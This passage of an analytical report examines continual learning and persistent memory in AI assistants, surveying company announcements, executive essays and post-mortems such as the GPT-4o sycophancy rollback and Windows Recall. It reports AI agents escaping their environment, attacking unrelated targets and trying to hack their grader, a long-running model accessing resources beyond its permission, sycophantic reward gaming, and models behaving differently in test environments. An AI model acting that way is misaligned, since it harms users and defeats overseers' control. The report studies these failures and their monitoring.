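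Another start-up, Trajectory, retrains models to fix failures it finds in records of customers' use. Baseten's *Powering Inference for the Continual Learning Era* describes how Baseten, which runs models for other companies, deploys a newly trained Trajectory adapter in about an hour. Baseten merges the adapter into the base model and checks that the result works correctly. It then splits traffic between the new and old versions, and promotes the new one only if it does better. It also logs which version answered each request. These checks catch broken or less useful models, but Baseten doesn't mention tests of refusals, sycophancy or other safety behaviour.

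AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026) describes a talk in which Trajectory's founder, Ronak Malde, discussed self-distillation, where a model learns from its own outputs. Problems with this method include "hint leakage", which presumably means the model learns to act as though it had seen hints available only in training. On privacy, Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning* introduces a talk by Trajectory's Arjun Karanam that covers learning from interactions without training on customer data.

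The table shows each announcement's grade on the five-step scale. An announcement counts as naming forgetting if it mentions a check that a new version hasn't become worse, and as naming privacy if it mentions keeping customers' models or memories separate.

| Announcement | Forgetting | Reward gaming | Privacy of training data | Drift in values | Repeated safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
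| Google, Nested Learning | Reasoned | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Cursor, Composer | Named | Decisive | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Engram, launch and interview | Named | Silent | Named | Silent | Silent |
| Baseten, on Trajectory | Named | Silent | Named | Silent | Silent |

### Learning that consists of notes

Many assistants improve with use only by taking notes. Hornstein describes Claude Code's "auto memory" this way in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*. Loomba and Leong (2026) argue in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that the difference between remembering someone and reading notes about them matters more as such systems become more convincing.

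Some products combine notes with updated weights. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve* that the start-up Noeri raised $110 million in November 2026. Noeri promises in *The plural of intelligence* that "every task, failure and correction becomes a lesson", and lists skills, tools and models among the things that improve. A customer can't tell from this how often a correction changes weights and how often it only changes instructions. Noeri's founders address safety in a broad sense, warning that the blind spots of a single superintelligence would become the world's. They propose many specialised AIs instead, though each of these would need testing.

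Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) shows why companies might want to combine notes with training. Engram gave models a fixed set of notes and used reinforcement learning to train them to use the notes well. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points. An auditor of such a system would need to examine more than the notes, because training has also changed how the model uses them.

### When updates outrun tests

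When a developer updates a model often, its system card can be out of date before testing is finished. Suppose a developer releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor can, and a full set of safety tests takes three days. If testers start on version 1 when it goes live, users will have version 15 by the time the results for version 1 are ready. Testing all 144 updates from a 30-day month one after another would take 432 days.

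The developer could run many tests in parallel and hold each version back until it passes. But Cursor wants the model it trains to be almost the same as the one that produced the data, because older data makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behaviour too far. With a three-day wait, users would be reacting to a version about 14 updates old. If training waited as well, each cycle would take 77 hours and there would be nine updates a month, so careful testing would remove most of the speed Cursor advertises.

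A short automatic safety test could fit into the five hours, alongside the tests Cursor already runs. It would need to compare each version with a fixed standard, such as the last fully tested version, because small declines can add up. Suppose a developer accepts a new version if its refusal rate on dangerous requests is at most one percentage point below the previous version's. If each update lowers the rate by a tenth of a point, every version passes, but the rate falls by 14.4 points over 144 updates. Jackson and colleagues mention only the risk that a version is worse than "the previous one". ZenML's *Verifiable Continual Learning for AI Agents in Production* describes a similar check by the company RELAI, which replays past work to make sure updates don't break existing capabilities.

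Repeated tests can also become less reliable. The Oxford essay warns that if evaluations enter a model's training, the model may learn to pass them instead of becoming safe. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, research lead for Composer 2, said that models can sometimes detect that an environment is fake and behave differently in it.

Testing only a sample of versions takes less work. If the developer tested every fifteenth version, or one every 75 hours, a single set of testers could keep up. But a fault that appeared just after a sampled version could remain live for almost six days before the next results. None of these developers proposes such a schedule for safety tests, but some try new versions on a sample of users. Baseten does this by dividing traffic. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, about software for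 this kind of training, suggests starting with users who opt in.

The Oxford essay also proposes limiting how far a model may move from its tested state, and retesting it if it passes that limit. None of the four announcements in the table includes such a limit. Adapters leave the original weights intact until the developer merges them, but a small change in weights can still cause a large change in behaviour. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* showed that one harmless update can set off hidden bad behaviour. The essay therefore expresses hope that researchers will learn to check directly, after every batch of updates, whether the mechanisms behind refusal have survived, though it acknowledges that the tools for this don't exist yet.

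The most practical safeguard is to keep an old version to return to. Baseten comes closest to describing this, since it keeps the old version in service while the new one is being tested. Going back is harder once the new version has produced training data. Baseten warns that a broken model "poisons the next round of training too", so a developer would also have to discard what later versions learned from it. Baseten's log of which version answered each request would help with that. Giving every customer a separate model creates far more versions to keep and test. A service that updated a separate model for each of 200 customers every hour would produce 4,800 versions a day.

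## Executive statements about lasting assistants

Engineers writing about Hope and Composer discussed measurable faults such as forgetting and reward gaming. Chief executives can describe products that nobody has built and raise dangers that no test covers, but they choose what to discuss, and their essays and interviews rarely commit their companies to anything. Between July 2025 and December 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft wrote about AI that comes to know a person, and Suleyman worried about what its users would believe. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI might escape human control, but traced the danger to capable agents and fast progress rather than memory.

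### An assistant that knows you deeply

On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg published Meta's short letter *Personal Superintelligence*. He wants everyone to have their own superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wrote that the most useful kind "knows us deeply". It would help people achieve their goals, be better friends and become who they aspire to be. They would reach it mainly through devices such as glasses that see what they see, hear what they hear and interact with them all day.

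Zuckerberg's letter has two sentences on risk. He wrote that superintelligence "will raise novel safety concerns", and that Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing them and careful about which models it releases openly, but he didn't name any of the concerns. He didn't mention privacy, although glasses that hear what the wearer hears also pick up what the wearer's friends and doctor say. He also didn't discuss how an assistant that spends years helping someone become the person they aspire to be will influence what they aspire to.

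Of these executives' statements, the letter most clearly presents persistence as purely beneficial. It mentions none of the six concerns. A public letter of about 600 words wouldn't be expected to include a threat analysis, but Zuckerberg did include the share of people who farmed 200 years ago and a criticism of rivals who, he claimed, would leave humanity living "on a dole".

He returned to the subject on 10 August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). In it, the assistant has become an agent that understands "everything you care about" and works around the clock on its owner's relationships, health, career and finances. This time Zuckerberg addressed privacy, announcing a private mode and promising that people could trust the agent with all their personal content, "knowing that no one else can access your information", much as encryption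 protects messages on WhatsApp (quoted in PPC Land). The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test* contrasts these promises with Meta's record on privacy and attention.

If Meta keeps the promise, it will have a harder time overseeing the agent. WhatsApp carries messages between people, whereas an agent reads and acts on them. If only its owner can see what the agent did last month, nobody else can notice that it has drifted or that someone has planted a false memory. OpenAI's "safety context" works only because OpenAI's systems can process a user's conversations. Meta could run similar checks on the user's device, but it would then have to find out about serious failures without seeing the content.

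PPC Land also found no mention of advertising, subscriptions or profit in the essay, although The Next Web reports that Meta plans to offer the agent free or at low cost. Zuckerberg's essay does not rule out advertising, which would give Meta a reason to prefer versions of the agent that bring people back.

### Memory and the appearance of a mind

In April 2025, Suleyman advertised Copilot as an assistant that remembers who its user is. On 19 August, in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), he warned about where such products might lead. He described "seemingly conscious AI", a system that convinces people it has an inner life whether or not it does. In a newspaper version the next month, *Seemingly conscious AI is coming* (2025), he called the debate about real consciousness a distraction, because the illusion will matter sooner. He feared that people would believe in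 the illusion so strongly that they would campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. According to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft AI chief tells us we should step back* (2025), he also worried about "AI-associated psychosis", in which people who use very human-sounding chatbots develop delusions or paranoia.

Memory contributes to the illusion. In a passage quoted by Reece (2025), Suleyman argued that a "coherent and persistent memory", combined with subjective experience, would lead to a claim that the AI has a sense of itself. The claim is harder to dismiss when an assistant that says it enjoyed last week's conversation can also recall what was discussed, and when it expresses the same tastes from one week to the next.

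Suleyman then asked readers to imagine having owned such a system for some time: "How would it feel to delete it?" The question matters for oversight as well as for the user's feelings. If an assistant's character has drifted, the developer may need to reset it or restore an older version. People who think of the assistant as a friend will object, and a company afraid of losing them has a reason to delay the correction.

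In the lines quoted by Willison (2025), Suleyman's proposed remedy is AI that "maximizes utility while minimizing markers of consciousness". He wanted it to always present itself as an AI and never claim to feel shame or jealousy, to suffer, or to want to live beyond human control. These examples all concern what an AI says, so a company could follow the advice with an assistant that remembers everything about a person but never claims to care. That would weaken the illusion, but the assistant would still praise the man with the café.

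Microsoft appears to have followed some of Suleyman's advice. Its help page for Copilot reminds users that it is a tool with no emotions of its own. Microsoft also owns and sells AI systems, which gives it a commercial reason to oppose rights for them. That doesn't make his argument wrong, and he deserves credit for naming memory as part of the problem when his own division was promoting the feature.

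### Systems that escape correction

One danger is that a user mistakes a chatbot for a person, and another is that a developer can't stop its own agent. Executives wrote far more about the second in 2026, after a group of OpenAI's agents left their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* reports that Altman, in an interview with the podcaster David Senra on 23 August 2026, was concerned about AI acting autonomously and possibly escaping human control. Headlines focused on another fear, that a few companies would control AI, which TechRadar wrote was probably aimed at Amodei. An interview like this is weak evidence of a company's priorities, because the host chooses the questions, reporters choose the quotations and the speaker may have a rival in mind.

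"Society and the model will evolve together," Altman said in the same interview. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), he meant that social choices should steer AI. But like the news recommender that Krueger and colleagues simulated, an assistant that remembers its users for years could also shape the preferences that are supposed to steer it.

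Two of Altman's colleagues were more specific. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believed that no lab had solved alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described "self-sovereign" agents that earn money and buy their own computing power. Such an agent would be much harder to get rid of than an assistant with a memory. Closing its account or deleting its notes might not stop it, because it could pay for servers elsewhere.

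The strongest warning from a chief executive came in September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next AI. Zuckerberg's 2025 letter had opened by presenting early signs of this as good news. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a "persistent botnet", a lasting network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

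This warning is stronger than the others because it starts from a real event, explains how the harm could grow and gives a date by which to judge it, though the word "could" makes the forecast hard to disprove. The self-sacrifice is the most interesting detail for questions about long horizons, because an agent that gives up its own run so that others succeed behaves as though outcomes beyond that run count. One would expect this behaviour from a horizon-extending incentive, but the agent could also be copying a pattern from human stories or following another agent's instructions.

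Amodei backed the warning with a commitment to give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, ongoing access to Anthropic similar to an employee's. They would report incidents and assess both the finished models and how they are trained. Launch posts and help pages leave open whether return visits count in training or in the choice of which version to release. Evaluators with this access could find out if they decided, or were asked, to examine it.

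He also said he would use extra time to study the alignment of today's models, which are capable enough to teach researchers a great deal. When people called for a pause in 2023, he wrote, such research would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The same reasoning supports waiting for evidence about persistence, since nobody could study how a year of memory affects an assistant until some assistants had kept their memories for a year.

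### The proposals of November and December

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published plans for limiting the pace of AI. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines possible legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the most advanced models. Memory and learning after release are not among the five, so whether the legislation would cover them depends on the rules under each principle.

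*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes several of the rules, under which companies would have to assess risks each time they begin "training or internal deployment of a new frontier model". On that wording, Anthropic wouldn't have needed a new assessment when it connected Claude's memory to an agent in August 2026, because the feature could run on an existing model. Continual learning is harder to classify. Cursor updates its model every five hours, so it would have to carry out more than four assessments a day if each update counted as a new frontier model, but its model could change for months without an assessment if none did. Legislators would need to define how much change makes a model new, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's proposed limit on movement away from a tested state would be a sensible starting point.

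Amodei's speed limit raises a similar problem. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. This is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. The rule assumes that one model improves another, separate model. A model that rewrites its own weights while in use has no separate successor to hold back, and it might never make a single jump in capability large enough to trigger the waiting period.

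Lifland estimated that the waiting period would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months. He assumed that the wait applied to every incremental improvement, which he called a generous assumption. It is most likely to fail for continual learning.

The waiting period could still help evaluators study persistence, though that has little to do with its purpose. It restricts what the company does with a new model but doesn't stop customers from using it, so evaluators could have two or three months of real use to examine by the time it ends. OpenAI's longest test of its always-on dots, by comparison, covered twelve linked tasks.

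OpenAI set out its plan in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They argued that AI should give people more power over their own lives, and that this is a reason both to build it and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) summarised their two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*: the limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a lab must show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each limit. Both principles concern capability and don't mention how long a system runs or what it retains.

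They proposed to measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage of n words and, before each word, assigns some probability to the word that actually comes next. Call these probabilities p1, p2 and so on. The loss is the average surprise,

L = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pn) / n

and perplexity is e to the power L. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. A better model has a lower score.

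The proposal uses the raw model's loss, measured before the training that turns it into an assistant. A year of saved notes doesn't change that loss. Updates after release, such as Cursor's, affect the recorded figure only if the developer measures again. Two assistants could therefore have the same loss even if one keeps nothing from one day to the next and the other has managed a user's finances for months.

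On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki, who had first suggested loss as the measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but wrote that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He also noted that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and to be helpful and honest. This matters for persistence because developers choose what to reward during reinforcement learning, and a horizon-extending incentive could enter at that stage. A limit based on loss alone would not cover it.

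Persistence would fit well in one part of OpenAI's plan, the first threshold, which Altman and Brockman wanted to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A lab might meet that condition for a chatbot by checking replies one at a time, but for an agent that works every day for months, the lab should have to show that it can follow the agent's behaviour over the whole period. Pachocki allowed for measurements other than loss, so a lab could include such a test without changing the proposal.

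### What the promises cost

Constantin noted that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it or what would happen if a lab didn't. OpenAI did report that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic went further on the day of the proposals, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

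Actions that require a company to sacrifice something are better evidence than essays, but a large sacrifice can produce only a short delay. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day version of the waiting period, which would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supported several of Amodei's proposals but objected that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good choices can make the risks very small.

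Mowshowitz also quotes Amodei on liability, in a passage that may matter more to individual users than the speed limits. Amodei wants AI companies to remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. Someone who had become dependent on an assistant over two years would probably have to show that the company could have foreseen it. An executive's essay doesn't oblige the company to do anything, but it could help prove that the company knew of the danger. Suleyman's question about deleting an assistant one has had for some time would be useful evidence.

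## What developers wrote after something went wrong

When a product fails in public, its maker comes under pressure to explain what it knew beforehand. Post-mortems are not neutral records, because companies mostly write them about failures that outsiders have already noticed and choose which causes to stress. But the staff who write them have to account for particular dates and decisions, and they often raise concerns that their colleagues left out at launch. In May 2025, for example, OpenAI disclosed in a post-mortem that memory can make sycophancy worse. It didn't mention this when it launched Dreaming a year later.

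### Windows Recall

Recall, which Microsoft announced on 20 May 2024, takes a picture of the screen every few seconds so that users can search for anything they have seen on their computer. *Introducing Copilot+ PCs* compared this to having a photographic memory. Its few sentences on safety say that the pictures stay on the computer and that users can delete them, pause Recall or exclude certain apps and websites. Privacy is the only safety concern mentioned in the current version, which Microsoft edited in June, so the original wording may have been different.

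Critics objected within days. The United Kingdom's data-protection regulator began making enquiries, according to the BBC's *UK watchdog looking into Microsoft AI taking screenshots*. Kris Shrishak, an adviser on AI and privacy, expected people to avoid some websites and confidential documents if they knew the computer was taking screenshots. Daniel Tozer, a privacy expert at a law firm, asked how people on a user's screen during a video call could consent. Microsoft told the BBC that a hacker would need to get hold of the device, unlock it and sign in.

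Windows Recall encrypted its pictures but extracted the text in them and kept it in an unencrypted database, according to Help Net Security's *TotalRecall shows how easily data collected by Windows Recall can be stolen*. Malware could read the database without anyone touching the computer. When the security researcher Kevin Beaumont tried this with an ordinary data-stealing program, Microsoft's security software detected the program but reacted too late, according to Willison's June 2024 summary of the test.

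On 7 June 2024, Microsoft announced in its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on. It also encrypted the database and required users to prove their identity before searching. Six days later it dropped the general release planned for 18 June and offered Recall first to volunteer testers. Microsoft presented the changes as a response to feedback and didn't admit that the original design was unsafe.

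In September, Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) described a more thorough redesign. Recall would process its data in an isolated part of the computer's memory, and a filter, on by default, would make it store fewer passwords, national identity numbers and card numbers. Microsoft's security team had spent months trying to break in, and an outside company had reviewed it separately, but Microsoft didn't publish what either of them found.

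Recall became available to ordinary users as an opt-in feature in April 2025. A year later, GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch* (2026) reported that Alexander Hagenah had written a tool to extract data from the new version, as he had for the first. Malware running in the user's own account could copy pictures after Recall decrypted them for viewing. Hagenah compared the design to a titanium vault door in a drywall wall. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, Microsoft replied that this was not a vulnerability, because Recall was working as documented.

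Encryption can protect a memory in storage, but a system has to decrypt it to use it. This applies to assistants as well as Recall, and OpenAI avoided the problem in ChatGPT agent by leaving memory out. Unlike an assistant, Recall only finds things and doesn't advise its user, so Microsoft had little reason to discuss flattery or dependence.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025, two weeks after extending ChatGPT's memory to all past chats. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When someone proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

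OpenAI gave a short explanation the next day and a much fuller one on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores each answer using several reward signals. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes, including some to memory, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

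A sum with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if each change looks harmless. Let P be the primary reward for an answer, T the reward for pleasing the user, and w the weight on T. The total is

(1 − w)P + wT

A candid answer has P = 8 and T = 4, and a flattering one has P = 5 and T = 9. Their totals are 8 − 4w and 5 + 4w, so the flattering answer scores higher when w is above 3/8. If one change raises w from 0 to 0.2, the candid answer still scores higher, 7.2 to 5.8. If a second change raises w to 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 6.6 to 6.4. Testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem.

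OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly looked for harm by malicious users rather than an assistant misleading ordinary ones. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the other evaluations looked good, and so did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users try a new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), who had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, praised this later one and thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over its testers.

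OpenAI also said in the review that it had seen a user's memory worsen the effects of sycophancy "in some cases", but had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy. It didn't describe the cases or explain how it had looked for a broad effect. This doesn't establish that there is no broad effect, especially since OpenAI failed to catch the fault in the first place. Outside researchers have since measured memory's effect on sycophancy in experiments.

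OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to consider blocking a launch over personality or other behaviour, even when the A/B tests look good. OpenAI's withdrawal of the update is already enough to make the review decisive on harm to the user.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to the version OpenAI later released, a detail missing from OpenAI's account. The return rate had become an important measure for the company by then. Choosing a version for its return rate would be the kind of outer loop that Krueger and colleagues tested. But users also preferred this version's answers, so the employees' account doesn't show how much the return rate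 counted.

### Long-term satisfaction as a goal

OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It didn't repeat this promise in the longer review. In August it reported in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it used feedback and was still improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It did not say whether it would use those measures in training.

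There is a good case for asking users later how the assistant's advice turned out. The man with the café enjoys the assistant's praise tonight, but in a year, with his savings gone, he may wish it had been blunter. A developer who asked him then would learn something that a thumbs-up can't reveal. But if his answer affects how the assistant is rewarded, asking him creates a horizon-extending incentive. The assistant could earn a better score a year from now by giving good advice, but also by lowering his expectations or becoming so involved in his decisions that he can't imagine doing without it. Memory would give it more ways to do any of these.

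In the August post, OpenAI denied that it was trying to hold people's attention. It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that "less time in the product is a sign it worked". But it also wrote, "We also pay attention to whether you return daily, weekly, or monthly", and reasoned that people who find ChatGPT useful will come back and "subscribe for the long haul". The post mentions the concern about incentives, which none of the launch posts for memory did.

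But people can come back for other reasons. The invented figures below show what 100 users of each of two versions might do over a month.

| What the users do | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Return because it helps them | 40 | 35 |
| Return because they no longer trust themselves to decide alone | 0 | 15 |
| Leave because they have solved their problem | 20 | 5 |
| Leave disappointed | 40 | 45 |

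Version B has the higher return rate, 50 to 40, so a company that looked only at return visits would choose it. But Version A helped 60 people and B only 40, if the 15 who have become dependent don't count as helped.

Frequent use may not be a sign of benefit. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. This doesn't prove that the use caused the harm, because lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. Whatever the cause, a chatbot with a high return rate may have many users who are doing badly.

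Long-term satisfaction would be a fairly benign goal if the developer measured it by results that the assistant can't easily influence. For a programmer, the measure might be whether the code still works after a month, and for a pupil, how well they do in an exam taken without the assistant. The developer would also need to follow up with people who had stopped using the product, since some of them left because it worked. It would be safer still if the developer used the results to find faults rather than training on them directly, and held back any release that failed a separate test for dependence.

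The goal would no longer be benign if a developer used return visits or subscriptions to measure satisfaction, then used that measure in the reward or to decide which version to ship. The April update illustrates this risk. OpenAI blamed short-term feedback, but if the employees are right about users returning daily, a longer-term measure also favored the sycophantic version, and giving more weight to return visits would have repeated the mistake.

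Evidence of what OpenAI did next is mixed. It added reminders to take breaks, and in August it made GPT-5 the default, although some users found it cold and missed its predecessor. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* cites a December report in the Wall Street Journal that Altman wanted "better use of user signals". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 had listed "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. A business target doesn't have to be used as a training reward, but it puts pressure on the people who choose between versions of a model.

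Gretchen Krueger (not the Krueger who studied hidden incentives), who worked on policy research at OpenAI, was alarmed in 2020 that vulnerable people were using Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's models. She later told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

### Safeguards in long conversations

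In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Their son, a Californian teenager, had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards were "less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but after many more messages it might give an answer its training was meant to prevent.

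OpenAI wrote that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. The weights stay the same during a chat, so the growing context must be the cause. The effect is similar to persona drift, though it happens within one session. A test that grades only the first reply would not detect this degradation.

OpenAI said it was working on longer conversations and on behaviour across several conversations. A week later, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it planned to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In October, it reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models had stayed over 95 per cent reliable in a new set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to cause failures. OpenAI didn't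 say how long these conversations were.

OpenAI also added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. In automatic grading, the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97 per cent of difficult conversations about reliance, up from 50 per cent for the previous version. These scores call for some caution, because clinicians who judged the models' responses on mental health, reliance and suicide agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

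OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. A Stanford laboratory compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 that autumn. Its director, Nina Vasan, found GPT-5 much better at recognising mental health problems, but told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

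Work on risks that span separate conversations took longer. OpenAI said in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) that a harmless-looking message can be part of a worrying pattern across several chats, and that its human reviewers consider a user's behaviour over time when the system flags an account. It described a new tool in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026).

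ChatGPT's safety summaries feature carries short factual notes from one conversation to later ones. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a note when there are signs that a user may be at risk of suicide, self-harm or harming someone else. ChatGPT uses the notes only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited but unspecified time.

OpenAI tested the whole set of changes, including new training, on difficult invented conversations. The table shows how much the rate of safe responses improved.

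| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, on GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

These improvements have no stated baseline, so a 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 per cent safe responses or from 60 to 90, which would leave very different levels of risk. In over 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with the notes and without them.

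The lower score for accuracy matters because a mistaken note could affect someone's later conversations. A novelist researching a murder might get more cautious answers from ChatGPT the next day and not know why. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement whether users can see or correct the notes, and its help page says that turning memory off doesn't stop limited safety uses of earlier context. The notes are still an advance in oversight across conversations, with a published test and a narrow purpose. But they are also a form of memory, so they need some of the same protections as other memory features.

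### A long-running model

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI reported a failure that it had caught before releasing a model to the public. The model had been working on very long tasks inside the company, and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. During limited internal use, it took unwanted actions that earlier tests hadn't revealed. It kept trying when older models would have stopped and gone back to the user. OpenAI paused access, built new safeguards and then restored limited use.

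Checking actions one at a time isn't enough for an agent that works for days. For example, if an office requires a manager's approval for any purchase over £1,000, an agent could buy a £3,000 set of furniture without approval by splitting it into six orders, each within the limit.

OpenAI's new monitor reviews a whole task as it develops and can pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI also turned the failures into tests. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember better kept their behaviour closer to what users wanted.

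To check the monitor, OpenAI recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity, but it published no rates. In one of the missed cases, the model had no good reason to access other computing resources belonging to the employee it was working for, but did so anyway, and it tried but failed to access some belonging to colleagues. OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access.

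A task counts as one session even if it lasts a week, so this monitor doesn't provide cross-session oversight. A monitor that checks only the current task could miss an agent misusing something it saved during an earlier one. OpenAI's later test of linked tasks for dots covers some of that gap.

### Patching and gradual deployment

OpenAI uses the episode to argue more broadly that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, and that test conditions never quite match real use. It therefore recommends releasing a system to a few people, watching it closely, and keeping the ability to pause it, so that each failure leads to a better test before more people have access. Dean Ball, speaking for the company, called for careful measurement and "an engineering mentality", and rejected both alarmism and complacency.

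The most detailed criticism came from Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI with pausing the model and being candid about it, and did not object to monitoring as one layer of defence. But Mowshowitz argued that the company had mostly become better at catching the attempts and hadn't removed the model's inclination to make them. A developer who keeps fixing only the latest symptom is "sitting on a time bomb", Mowshowitz wrote, because a more capable model will find ways to misbehave that nobody has built a test for. Restarting training might be the right response if such failures are common, though Mowshowitz conceded that this currently looks like an unreasonably high bar.

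OpenAI can answer part of this, since it also retrained the model to keep to its instructions. Mowshowitz doubted that forgetting was the real cause. OpenAI's results can't settle the question, because it described only in general terms how many more unwanted actions the safeguards caught and didn't report how often the model still attempted them. Publishing the rate of attempts before and after the changes would show whether the model itself had improved.

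The sycophancy failure is a better test of gradual deployment because more is known about what happened afterwards. Users noticed the April update's sycophancy at once, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. That supports releasing, watching and rolling back, though the launch wasn't really gradual, since it reached all of ChatGPT's users within two days. OpenAI wrote that it had returned people to a version with "more balanced behavior". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version, from March, was sycophantic too, and Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were. OpenAI kept the March version because it didn't want to lose the gains in mathematics, science and coding.

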